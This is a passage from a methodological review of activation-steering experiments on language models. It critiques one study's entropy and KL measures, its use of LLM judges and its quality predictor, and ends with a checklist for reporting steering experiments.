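If the six-token distributions for edits A and C occurred at two successive steps, the NBF would be the average of 2.65 and 4.62, or about 3.6. The NBF takes the exponential of each step's entropy before averaging, so a few very uncertain steps can dominate it. With nine steps at 2 candidates and one at 100, the NBF is 11.8, while the exponential of the average entropy is 3.0.

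The KL measure doesn't compare the baseline and steered next-token distributions, p and q. It uses the model's output map to convert three vectors at the steered layer into distributions over the vocabulary: the activation before steering, the activation after steering and the steering vector itself. The measure is

KL(before || vector) − KL(after || vector)

A positive value means steering moved the activation's distribution closer to the one for the target concept. Some movement is expected, since both methods push the activation towards the target concept's vector. The measure also stops at the steered layer, so it doesn't show how later layers processed the change.

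Jafari suggests using NBF and the KL measure together. If NBF rises, the KL measure should show whether probability moved towards the concept or merely spread out. In two runs on Christianity, NBF was similar, but only the run with the higher quality score had a clear shift in KL (0.22 against 0.11 for quality). Jafari chose this pair to illustrate the point, and the runs also differed in steering method and strength, so the comparison doesn't establish a general rule.

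GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rated the outputs for concept presence and coherence. Each judge's quality score is the product of its two ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 72 conditions, the judges' scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.86. Krippendorff's alpha, which also counts a difference in average score as disagreement, was only 0.23, because Gemini's average was 0.40 and GPT-4o mini's was 0.22. After Jafari standardized each judge's scores, alpha rose to 0.85.

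The judges largely agreed on which outputs were better, but not on how good they were. The intraclass correlation is reported as a measure of absolute agreement, but it matches the formula for consistency, which ignores a constant difference between judges. There were no human ratings to check the judges against.

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then predicted the quality score from the steering strength and summary statistics of the NBF and KL measures. Jafari trained it on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest.

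| | GPT-4o mini's scores | Gemini's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained (R²) | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.053 | 0.087 |
| Root mean square error | 0.073 | 0.116 |

The model explains about half of the variation in quality, which is useful but far from enough to replace reading the outputs. It is unclear how much of this comes from entropy and KL, because steering strength was also an input and probably affects quality, since very strong steering tends to damage text. A comparison with a model given only the strength, method and concept would show how much the internal signals add.

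The study concludes that such signals can predict success before the full text exists, but it computed the statistics over all 30 generated tokens. Testing that claim would require predicting success from only the first few tokens. Multiplying the concept and coherence scores can also give different failures the same result, as any combined score can. Fluent text that barely mentions the concept (concept 0.2, coherence 0.9) scores 0.18, the same as incoherent text full of the concept (concept 0.9, coherence 0.2).

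The results support recording entropy during steering, along with a measure of movement towards the target. They don't show how well KL between p and q predicts quality, because the study didn't measure it.

### Reporting checklist

A report on a steering experiment should give enough detail for another researcher to compute the same numbers:

- **Intervention.** Give the model, layer, token positions, source of the vector and numerical precision. State the strength both as a coefficient and as a fraction of the activation's length.
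- **Baseline.** Say whether p comes from the unmodified model or from one with an autoencoder in place, and report every measure at zero strength.
- **Text.** State who wrote the text, how many prompts there were and which positions the averages cover. Show the first few tokens separately, since effects can be concentrated there.
- **Target measure.** Name the wanted and unwanted tokens and report the change in each, as well as the difference. For open-ended text, describe the judge and give its separate scores.
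- **KL.** Write out the formula with the order of p and q, the unit, and whether the value is a sum or a mean over tokens.
- **Extremes.** Give the median and a high percentile or maximum next to the mean. Ferrara, for example, defines both the mean and the maximum JS over the positions in each run.
- **Entropy.** Report the mean signed change and the mean absolute change.
- **Flips.** Give the flip rate, the baseline gap between the top two tokens, the decoding method and some examples of the exchanged tokens.
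- **Side effects.** Report the divergence, entropy change and flip rate on neutral text and on task prompts. When comparing vectors, match them on KL and state the budget and tolerance.
- **Strengths.** Show each measure at several strengths instead of a ratio between two of them.
- **Uncertainty.** Calculate confidence intervals over prompts, not tokens.
- **Outputs.** Include randomly chosen examples of generated text, along with the positions that had the highest KL.
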